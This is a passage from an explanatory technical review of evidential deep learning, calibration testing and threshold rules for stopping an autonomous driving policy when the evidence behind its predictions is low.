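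None of the theorems rules out a good ranking of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. They mostly describe the best output on inputs that resemble the training data, and a detector needs the network to behave differently on other inputs, which it often does in practice. When Shen and colleagues reran the 2018 method with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, it detected house numbers with an AUROC of 96.2 per cent and small photographs of other objects with an AUROC of 86.3 per cent.

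This kind of ranking is weaker within the familiar data. Suppose the policy has trained on 20 frames of a narrow stone bridge and 200,000 frames of a motorway. The loss favours the same S for both, so vacuity may not reflect how much less training data the policy had for the bridge.

### Evidence from many networks

Shen and colleagues attribute the problem to the use of a single set of weights. An evidential network trained in the usual way has no equivalent of the disagreement between the members of an ensemble.

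Their proposed solution is bootstrap distillation. It first measures the disagreement between many networks and then trains one evidential network to reproduce it:

1. Draw 100 random subsets of the training data, each containing 80 per cent of it.
2. Train an ordinary classifier on each subset.
3. For each training input, collect the 100 probability vectors that the classifiers output.
4. Train a single network to output a Dirichlet that gives those vectors high density.

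The evidence now has a definite meaning, because S is high where classifiers trained on different subsets of the data agree. With bootstrap distillation, epistemic uncertainty fell steadily as the training set grew, as it should. Running the trained network still takes one forward pass.

Using many networks modestly improved the detection of unfamiliar images when CIFAR-10 was the familiar data. Average AUROC over four collections was 94.9 per cent, compared with 92.9 for the 2018 method. The benefit was larger on CIFAR-100, which is harder. There, an older method that distils an ordinary ensemble averaged 75.7 per cent, and the 2018 method averaged 66.9.

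The method requires 100 extra training runs. Shen and colleagues tried between 5 and 100 classifiers and found that using more improved detection, particularly on CIFAR-100. A team with enough compute to train that many may prefer to run a small ensemble directly, unless the controller is too slow for several forward passes.

Even this evidence has only an approximate scale. The subsets overlap heavily, so the classifiers vary less than they would if each were trained on a fresh dataset. The standard deviation of a simple average across 80 per cent subsets is half its standard deviation across fresh datasets of the full size. The distilled network also learns about the classifiers' disagreement only on the training inputs, so it has to extrapolate in the underpass. Since the classifiers supply the targets, engineers could add unlabelled frames of unusual scenes during distillation.

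### Repairs without an ensemble

Three recent methods are meant to address the criticism while training only one network, and their reported detection scores are competitive. The table gives the AUPR for networks trained on CIFAR-10, with two older methods for comparison.

| Method | House numbers | CIFAR-100 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 evidential loss | 79.1 | 84.2 |
| Density-aware evidential learning | 85.5 | 88.2 |
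| Flexible evidential learning | 91.2 | 88.4 |
| Generalised Bayesian method | 92.6 | 85.4 |
| Possibilistic method | 91.7 | 89.4 |

The generalised Bayesian scores varied by 5 or 6 points between runs, much more than the others. These scores measure ranking, so they barely test whether the amount of evidence is right.

*Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning* (Yoon and Kim, 2025) replaces the Dirichlet with a more general distribution that can have several peaks. This suits the earlier example of a lorry with only one side clear. A Dirichlet with parameters (1, 1, 26, 26) has its peak at an even split between left and right. The flexible version can have the same mean but one peak near "left" and another near "right". Yoon and Kim measure epistemic uncertainty by the variance of the probabilities, which is 0.43 for this two-peaked distribution and 0.01 for the Dirichlet.

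They prove that the new distribution contains the Dirichlet as a special case, can have several peaks, and gives predictions that are a weighted mixture of evidential and softmax predictions. They do not prove that uncertainty falls with more data, but they tested this by training on between 500 and 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. Average epistemic uncertainty fell with each increase in training images, while the 2018 method and density-aware learning showed no consistent trend.

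This is encouraging, but the loss does not explain the decline. The loss has no direct penalty on evidence, so its lowest value is at a single point for any amount of data, as in Jürgens and colleagues' second theorem. The decline probably depends on how training proceeds and on a normalisation step that limits the size of the network's outputs. Yoon and Kim acknowledge that their method still relies on external regularisation to control epistemic uncertainty.

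Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, reinterpret the evidence instead of trying to make it match the amount of data. They describe evidential training as a Bayesian update in which each label counts as 1/λ observations, which agrees with the formula that Shen and colleagues derived. They also prove that when S is large,

mutual information ≈ (K − 1) / (2S)

For the evenly split junction, with four actions and S = 100, this gives 0.015 nats, which matches the exact calculation. Vacuity is also proportional to 1/S when the prior weight is fixed, so the two measures rise and fall together. Liu and co-authors conclude that vacuity measures "distributional uncertainty", the spread of the Dirichlet for one fixed set of weights. They accept that it does not vanish with infinite data.

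They also compared the measures on increasingly corrupted images. Vacuity, mutual information and variance rose together, which is unsurprising because all three summarise the same Dirichlet. Disagreement within an ensemble followed a different pattern. This supports the critics, because it suggests that the spread of the Dirichlet is a poor substitute for uncertainty about the weights.

*Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (Ni, Houssineau and colleagues, 2026) starts from possibility theory, which gives each hypothesis a plausibility between 0 and 1. The most plausible hypothesis always gets 1, and under complete ignorance every hypothesis gets 1. The paper defines the plausibility of a set of weights by how well the weights fit the training data compared with the best-fitting set. A prediction is as plausible as the best-fitting weights that produce it.

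This definition responds correctly to the amount of data. Suppose half the tosses of a coin land heads. The plausibility that its chance of heads is 0.6 is 1 with no tosses, 0.82 after ten, 0.13 after a hundred, and practically zero after ten thousand.

Calculating these values for a large network is impractical, so Ni and colleagues approximate them by assuming that the network can change its prediction for one training example without fitting the others any worse. The target for that example then depends only on its own label. They prove a formula that makes training on these targets simple, and they check the assumption empirically.

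The approximation also loses much of the definition's appeal. If a prediction can change without affecting the fit to similar examples, those examples provide no evidence for it. Ni and colleagues point out that the approximation fails when identical inputs have conflicting labels, which they consider rare, but recordings of the evenly split junction come close to that case. The method also needs a penalty on evidence for wrong answers to stop the output from becoming arbitrarily sharp, and engineers again have to choose the penalty's weight.

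### A fixed threshold on vacuity

A rule such as "stop when vacuity exceeds 0.5" can work differently in different networks, because 0.5 does not mean the same thing in each. Under the loss that Shen and colleagues analysed, a driving policy with four actions has a vacuity of 0.80 on familiar frames when λ = 1, 0.29 when λ = 0.1 and 0.04 when λ = 0.01. The first policy would stop on an ordinary motorway and the other two would continue, even if all three had trained on the same recordings and ranked new frames in the same order.

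Engineers therefore have to refit the threshold whenever they change λ. Even then, vacuity is a poor guide to how much more data they need. If they collect recordings of flooded underpasses until vacuity there drops below the threshold, they could stop after only a few, because the loss favours the same S for one recording as for ten thousand. The car would then drive through flooded underpasses having learned very little about them.

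## How should the signal be tested before a decision depends on it?

Engineers should test the signal on the decision it will control, because the usual calibration score does not measure vacuity. They should measure how many errors the stop rule prevents in familiar scenes, how many unfamiliar scenes it catches, and how often it stops the car unnecessarily. These figures are of little use unless they are measured at the threshold the car will use and account for how rarely unfamiliar scenes occur on real roads. Even if the tests show no failures, the number of independent trials limits how low a failure rate they can establish.

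### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a network's confidence is from its actual accuracy. Engineers sort the test predictions into bins by top probability and compare accuracy with average confidence in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where bin b contains n_b of the n predictions. Suppose 800 of 1,000 frames have a confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.90, and the other 200 have a confidence of 0.60 and an accuracy of 0.50. The ECE is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.06.

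Expected calibration error (ECE) uses only the mean probabilities from an evidential network's output. If the network multiplied all its concentration parameters by 100, vacuity would fall to a hundredth of its value and ECE would not change.

A model can have a low ECE and still fail completely. Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki (2026), in *Ensemble-Based Dirichlet Modeling for Predictive Uncertainty and Selective Classification*, trained an evidential network on little data with many classes and phased in the evidence penalty too quickly. The network learned to give every class the same, ever larger amount of evidence. Its accuracy and confidence both fell to chance level, which would be 0.1 with ten classes, so its ECE looked excellent. Vacuity would be close to zero, as it is when strong evidence supports all ten classes equally.

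### Epistemic calibration

Hoarau proposes a stricter test, epistemic calibration, for networks that output second-order distributions. It groups inputs by the whole distribution instead of the mean alone and requires the mean to be right within every group.

Suppose a network decides only whether to brake. It outputs concentration parameters of (7, 3) for some frames and (70, 30) for an equal number of others. Both give braking a mean probability of 0.7, but vacuity is 0.2 in the first group and 0.02 in the second. If drivers braked in 50 per cent of the first group and 90 per cent of the second, the network would pass an ordinary calibration test, because the average is 70 per cent. It would fail a test of epistemic calibration, which requires 70 per cent in each group.

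Hoarau also restates the condition in terms of variance. Let r be the true frequency in a group and m the network's mean. If p is a probability drawn from the network's output distribution, then

average of (r − p)² = (r − m)² + variance

The network is epistemically calibrated if the left-hand side equals the variance it reports. Hoarau's expected epistemic calibration error averages the difference between the two over all groups.

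Hoarau presents this as a check that the reported uncertainty matches the real error, but the variance appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves (r − m)². In the first group above, the error is (0.5 − 0.7)² = 0.04 whether the network outputs (7, 3) or (700, 300). Multiplying every concentration parameter by 100 would change neither this score nor ECE. The test can show that a network's mean is wrong where its vacuity is high, but not whether the vacuity itself is too high or too low.

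Hoarau compared several methods on ten yes-or-no tasks made from CIFAR-10, but did not include an evidential network. Dropout sampling and a closely related method did well. Of the methods that suit the test, a random forest, which averages many decision trees, was the worst. Bayesian logistic regression was second worst, which Hoarau attributes to its straight decision boundaries. However, its error was 0.24 on the truck task and rounded to zero on the other nine, so a single failed run could also explain its rank.

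The measure also needs a lot of test data. With an ensemble, each group is a region of a space with one dimension per ensemble member, and most regions contain no test inputs. In a simple two-dimensional problem with 10,000 test points, about 200 groups gave the best estimate.

### What a calibrated spread adds

Hoarau proves that in an epistemically calibrated model, the spread of the distribution adds no information about the label beyond the mean. In such a model, every group's frequency equals its mean, so two groups with the same mean have the same frequency, whatever their spreads. In a calibrated version of the braking example, the prediction "brake" is wrong 30 per cent of the time whether the vacuity is 0.2 or 0.02.

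A perfectly calibrated vacuity therefore doesn't help predict errors on familiar data once the mean is known, though it can still be useful in other ways.

A link between vacuity and errors may reveal miscalibration. When drivers braked in 50 per cent of one group and 90 per cent of the other, errors were more common at high vacuity. Engineers could make the policy stop at high vacuity, or correct the mean probabilities to 0.5 and 0.9, after which the top probability would be enough to decide when to stop.

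Vacuity may also detect unfamiliar inputs. The theorem assumes calibration on the inputs in question, and calibration on dry suburban streets does not carry over to the flooded underpass.

Finally, the network's spread may show whether more information would help, as it would for the untested coin but not for the tested one. The theorem concerns one label at a time, so it does not rule out a signal that distinguishes these cases. Engineers need more than one label per input to check whether the spread distinguishes them correctly.

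### Tests with two labels

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a network that predicts from an X-ray whether a broken bone needs a cast. Suppose it outputs 50 per cent for each scan in a large set. Every scan might be truly ambiguous, or half might clearly need a cast and half clearly not, with the network unable to tell which. With one doctor's label per scan, the labels split evenly in both cases. If two doctors label each scan independently, they disagree half the time in the first case and never in the second.

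The same idea tests the size of the spread. For a yes-or-no question,

chance that both labels are yes = mean² + variance

For the untested coin, the probability of two heads is 1/4 + 1/12 = 1/3, as in Savage's argument. Engineers can collect the inputs for which the network outputs a flat distribution, obtain two labels for each, and check whether both labels are "yes" for about a third of them.

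Ahdritz and colleagues call a network higher-order calibrated if, among inputs with the same output, the true probability vectors are spread exactly as that output describes. Two labels per input are enough to test the mean and variance of these vectors. Testing finer details of their distribution takes more labels per input, and many more inputs. For a policy with four actions, the paper's bound gives about 2,000 inputs with two labels each, or about 40,000 with ten labels each, for each group of inputs with the same output. These numbers are for estimating the spread of the labels to within 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 2, with 95 per cent confidence.

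Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, use pairs for training as well as testing. Their network predicts two people's labels for the same input, and may look at the first label when it predicts the second. If it already knows the true probabilities, looking does not help. The amount by which its prediction changes gives the variance:

variance for an answer = p × (p after seeing that answer once − p)

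With the untested coin, one head moves the estimate from 1/2 to 2/3, an increase of 1/6. The variance is therefore 1/2 × 1/6 = 1/12, which is the correct value.

They compared this method with others on CIFAR-10H, a set of CIFAR-10 photographs, each labelled by at least 50 people. The "actual error" in the table is the squared difference between the network's probabilities and the shares of people who chose each label. The reported variance should match this error on average. The harder version adds classes and scrambles the middle of each picture.

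| Method | Reported variance | Actual error | Reported variance, harder version | Actual error, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 evidential loss | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |
| Ensemble of eight | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Trained on pairs, best version | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The evidential network's actual error was eight times its reported error, and thirteen times on the harder version of the task. Much of this gap came from its mean probabilities, which also had by far the worst ordinary calibration. The ensemble's probabilities were much better, but its reported error was also too low, and its reported variance did not rise on the harder task.

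Johnson and colleagues also tested a stop rule based on predicting pairs of expert paths. They trained a policy on paths that experts took across a frozen lake with one unsafe patch. The experts always knew where the patch was, but the policy received its location only half the time. For each proposed path, the rule divides the path's probability by its probability once the policy has been given an example of an expert taking that same path. A low ratio means that the expert had information the policy lacked. When the patch's location was hidden, the rule rejected the risky shortcuts, and the policy took a safe way round. If the pair predictions are calibrated, the rule also limits how often the policy does something an expert never would.

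*The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues, 2026) works out how many pairs such tests require for binary labels. The method adds a little random noise to the network's outputs, which makes the error easier to estimate. The uncertainty in the estimate then shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n for n pairs, and no method can do substantially better. Making the estimate ten times as precise therefore takes about 100 times as many pairs. The same data can be used to correct the mean and spread of an existing network.

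Driving recordings do not contain such pairs, because only one driver meets each scene at each moment. Engineers could show the same frame to several drivers, but people may choose differently at a screen than on the road. A network can also pass the test without being useful. If it outputs the same distribution for every frame, and that distribution correctly describes the whole mixture of frames, it is perfectly calibrated, but its output cannot be used to decide when the car should stop.

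### Risk-coverage curves

A stop rule needs a signal that ranks cases well. Engineers can test the ranking with a risk-coverage curve. They sort the test cases from most to least certain, accept a growing share, and plot the error rate among accepted cases (the risk) against the share accepted (the coverage). A random signal gives a flat line at the policy's overall error rate.

The table shows two made-up signals for a policy that errs in 5 per cent of cases.

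| Coverage | Error rate, signal A | Error rate, signal B |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 90% | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| 50% | 1.5% | 0.5% |

Signal A is better for a car that can rarely hand over control, and signal B is better for one with a human ready half the time. Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, which can hide this difference. The area also depends on the policy's underlying accuracy, so a more accurate policy can get a better score with a worse stop signal.

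Hofman and colleagues ran this test with their software library probly, using accuracy instead of risk, so a larger area is better. For unfamiliar images they used AUROC, which here is the chance that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar one. ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. All figures are percentages, averaged over three runs.

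| Test | Softmax | Ensemble | 2018 evidential loss | Posterior Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area under accuracy curve, CIFAR-10 | 99.3 | 99.7 | 98.7 | 98.9 |
| Area under accuracy curve, ImageNet | 92.7 | 93.5 | 90.7 | 87.9 |
| AUROC, similar unfamiliar images, CIFAR-10 | 87.2 | 90.1 | 86.1 | 83.7 |
| AUROC, dissimilar unfamiliar images, CIFAR-10 | 91.2 | 92.8 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| AUROC, similar unfamiliar images, ImageNet | 77.7 | 78.3 | 73.5 | 54.7 |
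| AUROC, dissimilar unfamiliar images, ImageNet | 77.9 | 82.0 | 74.3 | 56.4 |

Both evidential methods did worse than softmax in every row. The gap is small on CIFAR-10, where the 2018 method's score for dissimilar images varied by about two points between runs. Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki note that evidential training is especially fragile with many classes, so ImageNet is a hard case for it. A policy with four actions is closer to CIFAR-10 because it has so few classes.

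Hofman and colleagues also tested whether uncertainty can be used to choose helpful new training data. On CIFAR-10, each method started with 1,000 labelled images and added 1,000 more in each of nine rounds. A softmax network averaged 79.4 per cent accuracy over the rounds when it chose images at random and 81.5 when it chose images where its top two probabilities were close. The ensemble averaged 84.3 per cent, mostly because it was a better classifier. The 2018 evidential method averaged only 62.2. On a dataset of 26 handwritten letters, it averaged 18 per cent, compared with 93 for softmax with random choices. With accuracy that low, the network had probably barely learned the task, so the experiment is a poor test of whether its evidence can be used to pick useful examples.

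*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) likewise found that a full ensemble beat softmax and dropout on accuracy, calibration and detection of unfamiliar images. A less resource-intensive version, whose members share most of their weights, showed almost no disagreement between members, so the advantage seems to require separate networks.

Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki train an ensemble of softmax networks and choose the Dirichlet that matches the mean and variance of the networks' probabilities. If the networks' probabilities for braking average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the variance formula gives S = 0.25/0.01 − 1 = 24. They report that ranking cases by this Dirichlet's variance was at least as good as evidential training for choosing which ones to answer.

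Ensembles are not always more accurate than evidential networks. *Adapting Evidential Neural Networks to Test-Time Neighbor Fusion Improves Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) compared the two at predicting numerical properties of molecules. On the smallest dataset, with 272 training molecules, the typical error of a five-member ensemble was 69 per cent larger than that of an evidential network. The ensemble members used a different training loss, which may explain part of the gap. The evidential network's uncertainty estimates were still poor on other datasets, where intervals meant to contain 90 per cent of the true values contained only 41 to 81 per cent.

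### When unfamiliar scenes are rare

AUROC does not depend on how common unfamiliar inputs are, but the usefulness of an alarm does. For example, a detector might catch 90 per cent of unfamiliar frames and give a false alarm on 5 per cent of familiar ones. If one frame in 1,000 is unfamiliar, then in a million frames it flags 900 of the 1,000 unfamiliar ones. It also flags 49,950 of the 999,000 familiar ones, so under 2 per cent of its alarms are real.

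| Share of frames that are unfamiliar | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 95% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% |

Benchmarks usually resemble the first row. Hofman and colleagues, for example, trimmed their test sets so that half the images were unfamiliar. This balance makes methods easy to compare, but it doesn't show how often a car would stop without reason.

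The detector in this example is better than any in the table above. Its AUROC is about 98 per cent if the scores of familiar and unfamiliar frames follow bell curves of equal width. If one frame in 1,000 is unfamiliar, the detector would have to cut false alarms from 5 per cent to 0.09 per cent of familiar frames, while still catching 90 per cent of unfamiliar ones, for half of its alarms to be correct. Under the same assumption about the scores, this would require an AUROC of about 99.9 per cent.

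Engineers should report the detection rate at a false-alarm rate the system can tolerate. At ten frames a second, a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent means one false alarm every two seconds on average. The acceptable rate depends on how harmful a needless stop is compared with a missed one.

### Setting a threshold on held-out data

Networks often assign more evidence to frames they trained on, so engineers have to choose the threshold on other frames. They should then measure performance on a third set, because the threshold will perform slightly better on the frames used to choose it than on new ones.

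Conformal prediction turns this into a procedure with a guarantee. For a limit on false alarms, it works as follows:

1. Run the trained network on n familiar held-out frames and record the vacuity of each.
2. Choose a tolerable false-alarm rate a and multiply (n + 1) by (1 − a), rounding up. The threshold is the vacuity with that rank, counting from the smallest.
3. Stop whenever a new frame's vacuity exceeds the threshold.

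With 999 held-out frames and a limit of 1 per cent, the threshold is the 990th smallest vacuity. If a new frame is exchangeable with the held-out ones, meaning that every order of the 1,000 frames is equally likely, its vacuity is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. The chance that it ranks above 990th is therefore at most 10 in 1,000. This limit holds on average over possible held-out sets. With any one set of this size, the false-alarm rate would usually be between about 0.5 and 1.7 per cent.

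The guarantee holds however bad the signal is. If the network output random numbers as vacuity, the procedure would still keep false alarms to 1 per cent, but it would catch only 1 per cent of unfamiliar frames.

Conformal prediction is more commonly used to output a set of options that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90 per cent. A car could act when the set contains one action and stop when it contains several. But the 90 per cent is an average over all inputs. If narrow bridges make up 2 per cent of frames, the set could contain the right action in 91 per cent of other frames but only 41 per cent of bridge frames.

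Hofman and colleagues measured this effect on images labelled by several people. On microscope images of mouse bone, four conformal methods all reached about 90 per cent coverage on average, but for roughly a quarter of the images, the prediction set covered less than 90 per cent of the labels people had given.

The guarantee also doesn't apply separately to the frames where the car acts. Suppose the sets miss the right action in 5 per cent of all frames, and the car acts in half of all frames. If all the misses fall in that half, the car is wrong in 10 per cent of the frames where it acts.

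All these guarantees lapse when conditions change, because new frames are no longer exchangeable with the held-out ones. A threshold set on dry daylight frames gives no guarantee in the flooded underpass. Vacuity there might exceed the threshold and stop the car, as engineers hope, or it might stay below the threshold and let the car drive on. In snow, vacuity might exceed the threshold on nearly every frame, including those the policy could handle. Engineers can recalibrate with frames from snowy roads, but not for conditions they haven't foreseen.

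### How many trials are enough?

Suppose the complete system, including its stop rule and fallback, finishes n test runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np). This is 5 per cent when np is about 3. With 95 per cent confidence, the failure rate is therefore below

3 / n

Showing that failures happen in fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs takes about 30,000 runs without a failure. If one run fails, it takes about 47,000 runs in total.

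The runs must be independent and representative of real use. At ten frames a second, a car records 30,000 frames in 50 minutes, but consecutive frames are nearly identical, so these are closer to one trial than to 30,000. The count must also restart if engineers change the network or adjust the threshold in response to a failure.

Staged tests can reduce the number of drives needed. Suppose unfamiliar scenes occur in one drive in 1,000. If the system handles 30 independent unfamiliar scenes without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate in such scenes is below 10 per cent, which means that these failures occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 drives. This takes 30 staged scenes instead of 30,000 ordinary drives, but it covers only failures in unfamiliar scenes. It also assumes that the estimate of one drive in 1,000 is right and that the staged scenes are typical of what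 the car will meet. The second assumption is hard to defend, because engineers can stage only the scenes they have thought of.

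## What rule should turn low evidence into a stop?

If the network's probabilities are right, the best rule for a single decision uses only the mean probabilities, not the amount of evidence behind them. Using vacuity as well makes sense if the system can wait for more information, or if its designers distrust the network in unfamiliar scenes. A third, more disputed reason is caution about probabilities that rest on little evidence. Over many steps, the rule must also keep brief false alarms from repeatedly stopping the system. Several theorems show that a system can learn safely by handing control to a trusted mentor, but they assume much more than an evidential network provides.

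### One decision

Suppose a wrong action costs 1, a right one costs nothing and the fallback always costs c. An action with mean probability m_k of being right has an expected cost of 1 − m_k. The most probable action is therefore the cheapest, and it is at least as good as the fallback when

m_max ≥ 1 − c

This is Chow's rule, and *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* traces its cost model to Chow's 1970 paper. With c = 0.15, the car acts when its top probability is at least 0.85. With four actions, the top probability is always at least 0.25, so the car never stops if c is 0.75 or more.

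The rule doesn't need precise probabilities. If the fallback cost c is 0.2, the decision depends only on whether the top probability is above 0.8, and *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. The fallback cost can also vary with the input, as in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), so engineers could set it higher on a motorway than on a quiet street.

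Chow's rule treats the flooded underpass and the four-way junction alike, because the mean probabilities are 0.25 in both. The car stops at both if c is below 0.75 and acts at both otherwise. More detailed costs don't help. If action a costs L(a, k) when k was the right action, its expected cost is

Σ m_k × L(a, k)

Averaging over the whole Dirichlet gives the same sum, because the cost is linear in the probabilities. The spread drops out.

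Part of the trouble at the junction is that the rule counts every difference from the recorded driver as a wrong action, even though all four actions are fine there. Engineers could instead train the network to predict whether a proposed action is safe, as Shithil and Liu did for their robot arm. If going left at the junction has evidence of 96 for "safe" and 0 for "unsafe", its mean probability of being safe is 0.99. In the underpass, with no evidence for either, the mean is 0.5. With c = 0.15, Chow's rule then acts at the junction and stops in the underpass without using vacuity. But this network needs examples of unsafe actions, which ordinary driving recordings rarely contain.

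### Reasons to use vacuity as well

The value of waiting depends on the spread. Suppose a system has to predict the next toss of a coin, a wrong prediction carries a loss of 1, and the system can watch one toss first. For the untested coin, watching reduces the chance of a wrong prediction from 0.5 to 0.333, so it is worth accepting a loss of up to 0.167 to watch. For the coin with 10,000 tosses, watching reduces the expected loss by only 0.00005.

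For a car, waiting helps only if the next frames contain something new. Ten nearly identical frames of floodwater provide little more evidence than one. If waiting can't reduce the uncertainty, Plaut would have the system pass the risky decision to a supervisor, who may still choose to take the risk.

A separate reason is that the network's probabilities may be wrong. Chow's rule is optimal only when the probabilities are exact, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and refusals when the probabilities are inexact, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. But a stricter threshold for "keep lane" would apply equally on the motorway and in the underpass, whereas vacuity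 can differ between them.

For example, suppose the top action has a mean probability of 0.90 and vacuity is 0.12. Tests on staged scenes suggest that half the frames with outputs like this are unfamiliar, and that the top action is right in only 40 per cent of those. If 0.90 is correct for the familiar half, the overall chance of being right is

0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.65

With c = 0.15, the car should stop. This is still Chow's rule, but it uses the engineers' probability instead of the network's. It works only because the network is miscalibrated on unfamiliar frames. In an epistemically calibrated model, the spread does not help predict errors once the mean is known.

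The remaining reason is caution about ambiguous probabilities. Many people would rather bet on the tested coin than the untested one, even at the same odds. The standard objection, as with Pearl's suspect coin, is that someone who maximises expected utility and trusts their own beliefs has no reason for this preference, because only the mean probability affects expected utility. This caution therefore requires either giving up expected utility or not settling on a single set of beliefs.

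### A rule on lower probabilities

Walley (1996) took the second course, with a method for predicting the colour of the next marble from a bag whose contents are unknown. It gives each colour a lower and an upper probability. Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, sets out the calculation:

1. Choose a total prior strength s, and consider every Dirichlet prior whose concentration parameters add up to s.
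2. Update each prior with the observed counts. If option k appeared a_k times in n observations, and a prior gave it a share t_k of the strength, its new mean is (a_k + s × t_k) / (n + s).
3. Report the lowest and highest of these means:

lower probability = a_k / (n + s)

upper probability = (a_k + s) / (n + s)

Before any observations, the interval runs from 0 to 1. After n observations its width is s / (n + s), so the first s observations halve it. After one red marble in six draws, with s = 2, the probability that the next marble is red is between 0.125 and 0.375. A single flat Dirichlet gives 0.25 if the colours are "red" and "other", but 0.17 if there are six named colours. Walley wanted to avoid that dependence on how the colours are listed.

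If s equals the number of options and evidence replaces the counts, the lower probability is the belief b_k of subjective logic and the width of the interval is the vacuity. *Statistical inference with belief functions* (2026) notes that belief functions in general are a special case of lower probabilities. A cautious version of Chow's rule therefore acts only if the largest belief is at least 1 − c.

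In this example, a road scene has evidence (18, 0, 0, 0) and the fallback cost is 0.15, so the threshold is 0.85. The last column gives the evidence for "keep lane" at which the policy would start to act under each rule, if the other actions have no evidence.

| Quantity compared with 0.85 | Value | Decision | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, (18 + 1)/22 | 0.86 | Act | 16 |
| Belief, 18/22 | 0.82 | Stop | 22.7 |
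| Lower probability with s = 2, 18/20 | 0.90 | Act | 11.3 |
| Lower probability with s = 1, 18/19 | 0.95 | Act | 5.7 |

In the second row, the mean rule acts and the belief rule stops. According to Bernard, the suggested values of s are 1 and 2. With either value, the cautious rule would also act, and it would need less evidence than the mean rule. The stop therefore comes from the evidential convention of setting the prior weight to the number of options. With ten actions instead of four, the belief rule would require evidence of 57.

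If the mean of 0.86 is right, acting has an expected loss of 0.136, so the belief rule adds 0.014 to the expected loss every time it stops in this situation. If the true probability is 0.82, acting has an expected loss of 0.18, and stopping reduces it by 0.03. A person who trusts the mean would accept the risk of the second case, because the average over all the possibilities favours acting. Someone who has no single prior to average with can instead use lower and upper probabilities, which Bernard describes as reasonable betting rates for or against an event. Such a person would pay up to 0.82 for a ticket worth 1 if "keep lane" is right.

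The belief rule does not fix the problem at the junction, where the top belief is 0.24 and the car stops, but it works better on the safe-or-unsafe question. Suppose stopping carries a high penalty, c = 0.6, so that the car acts if the chance of safety is at least 0.4. With no evidence, the car acts under the mean rule because the mean is 0.5, but stops under the belief rule because the belief in "safe" is 0. With evidence of 48 for safe and 48 for unsafe, the mean is 0.5 and the belief is 0.49, so the car acts under both rules. The belief rule separates missing evidence from a known risk here, but only because the penalty for stopping is so high, as it might be where stopping is itself dangerous.

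### Many steps

A stop rule that seems reliable on one frame can be unusable over a whole drive. If it stops the car needlessly on one frame in 1,000, and frames are independent, the chance of at least one needless stop in 1,000 frames is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.63

At ten frames a second, 1,000 frames is 100 seconds of driving. Reducing the chance of at least one false stop in that time to 5 per cent would require a false-stop rate of about 1 in 20,000 frames.

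Real frames aren't independent, which makes needless stops rarer but longer. If false alarms came in runs of ten frames, the same rate of one false alarm per 1,000 frames would cause a needless stop in about 10 per cent of these 100-second periods.

A persistence condition requires several high readings in a row before the car stops. If false alarms were independent from frame to frame, requiring two in a row would cut the chance of a needless stop in 1,000 frames from 63 per cent to 0.1 per cent. If they came in runs of ten, the same condition would filter out none of them. Engineers therefore have to measure how long false alarms last before choosing the condition.

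Persistence also delays real stops. If the rule needs three high readings, the third comes 0.2 seconds after the first, and a car at 30 metres a second travels 6 metres in that time. If the detector catches each unfamiliar frame independently 90 per cent of the time, it catches three in a row only 73 per cent of the time. Requiring any three of the last five raises the chance of triggering the stop to 99 per cent. Engineers can also let an extremely high reading stop the car at once and apply the persistence condition only to moderate ones.

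Vacuity may also hover around the threshold. Suppose it takes the values 0.45, 0.52, 0.49, 0.51, 0.48, 0.35 and 0.28 on successive frames. With a single threshold of 0.5, control switches between the policy and the fallback four times in under a second. The usual remedy is hysteresis, the use of separate thresholds for stopping and resuming. If the car stops above 0.5 and resumes only below 0.3, control switches twice. The gap between the thresholds has to be wider than the normal jitter in the signal, but a wider gap keeps the car in its fallback for longer.

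A latch keeps the system in its fallback until something other than the signal, such as a person, releases it. In the CoinRun experiments, a request for help gave the mentor control for the rest of the level. An earlier version handed control back to the agent, but Plaut is most interested in high-stakes uses, where the mentor should take over whenever there is substantial uncertainty. A latch also helps when the signal recovers but the danger remains. For example, a car that has stopped facing a plain wall may get a low vacuity reading while the flood is still beside it. But latching makes false alarms more disruptive. With the 63 per cent figure above, most drives would need a person to release the car within two minutes.

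### No action by default

These rules all start with a policy that proposes an action on every frame, then decide whether to block it. Agarwal, Kumar V and colleagues (2018), in *Better Safe than Sorry*, reversed the default. Their accumulator policy does nothing until it has built up enough evidence for one action:

1. Each observation adds some evidence to a running total for each action.
2. Softmax turns the totals into a confidence for each action.
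3. The policy acts when one confidence exceeds a threshold, and otherwise waits for another observation.

With ten possible actions, every total starts at zero and every confidence at 0.1, so a policy that has observed nothing does nothing.

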